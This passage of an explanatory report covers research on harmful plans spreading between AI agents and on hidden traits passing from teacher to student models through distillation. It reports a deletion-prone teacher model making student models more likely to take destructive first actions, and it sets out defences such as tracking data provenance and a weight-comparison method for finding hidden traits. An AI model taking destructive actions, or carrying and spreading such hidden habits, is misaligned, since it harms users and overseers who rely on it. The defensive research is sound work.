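Here d is the number of agents that an affected agent passes its work to before someone stops it, and q is the probability that each of them adopts the harmful plan. If d is 3 and q is 0.4, each case leads to 1.2 more on average, and the plan can keep spreading. If d falls to 2, each case leads to only 0.8 more on average, and the plan tends to die out. The researchers haven't tested these defences. Limiting communication also has a drawback, since Argon's agents did so well only because they could share their results.

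Filtering the content of training data offers much less protection. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's preference for dolphins from its faithful paraphrases of other text. The effect was about as strong when that text contradicted the preference (18 percentage points) as when it was unrelated (19 points). The paper suggests recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model for bad traits. Dang and colleagues recommend also testing the student on ambiguous tasks where a hidden habit would show.

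A developer could also reduce the risk, though not remove it, by choosing a teacher whose base model differs from the student's. When a Qwen student learned from the deletion-prone Llama teacher in Dang and colleagues' study, its rate of destructive first actions rose by 9 percentage points, compared with 34 points for a Llama student.

These tests work best when the developer knows what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that can find an unknown trait. It compares how a student's weights change when the student learns from several datasets made by the same teacher. The changes specific to each task differ between datasets, but the hidden trait pushes the weights in the same direction every time. The developer can amplify this direction to see what the trait is, or remove it from the student. The method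 found and suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance on the students' tasks. It is still unknown whether it would work as well on a habit such as deleting files.
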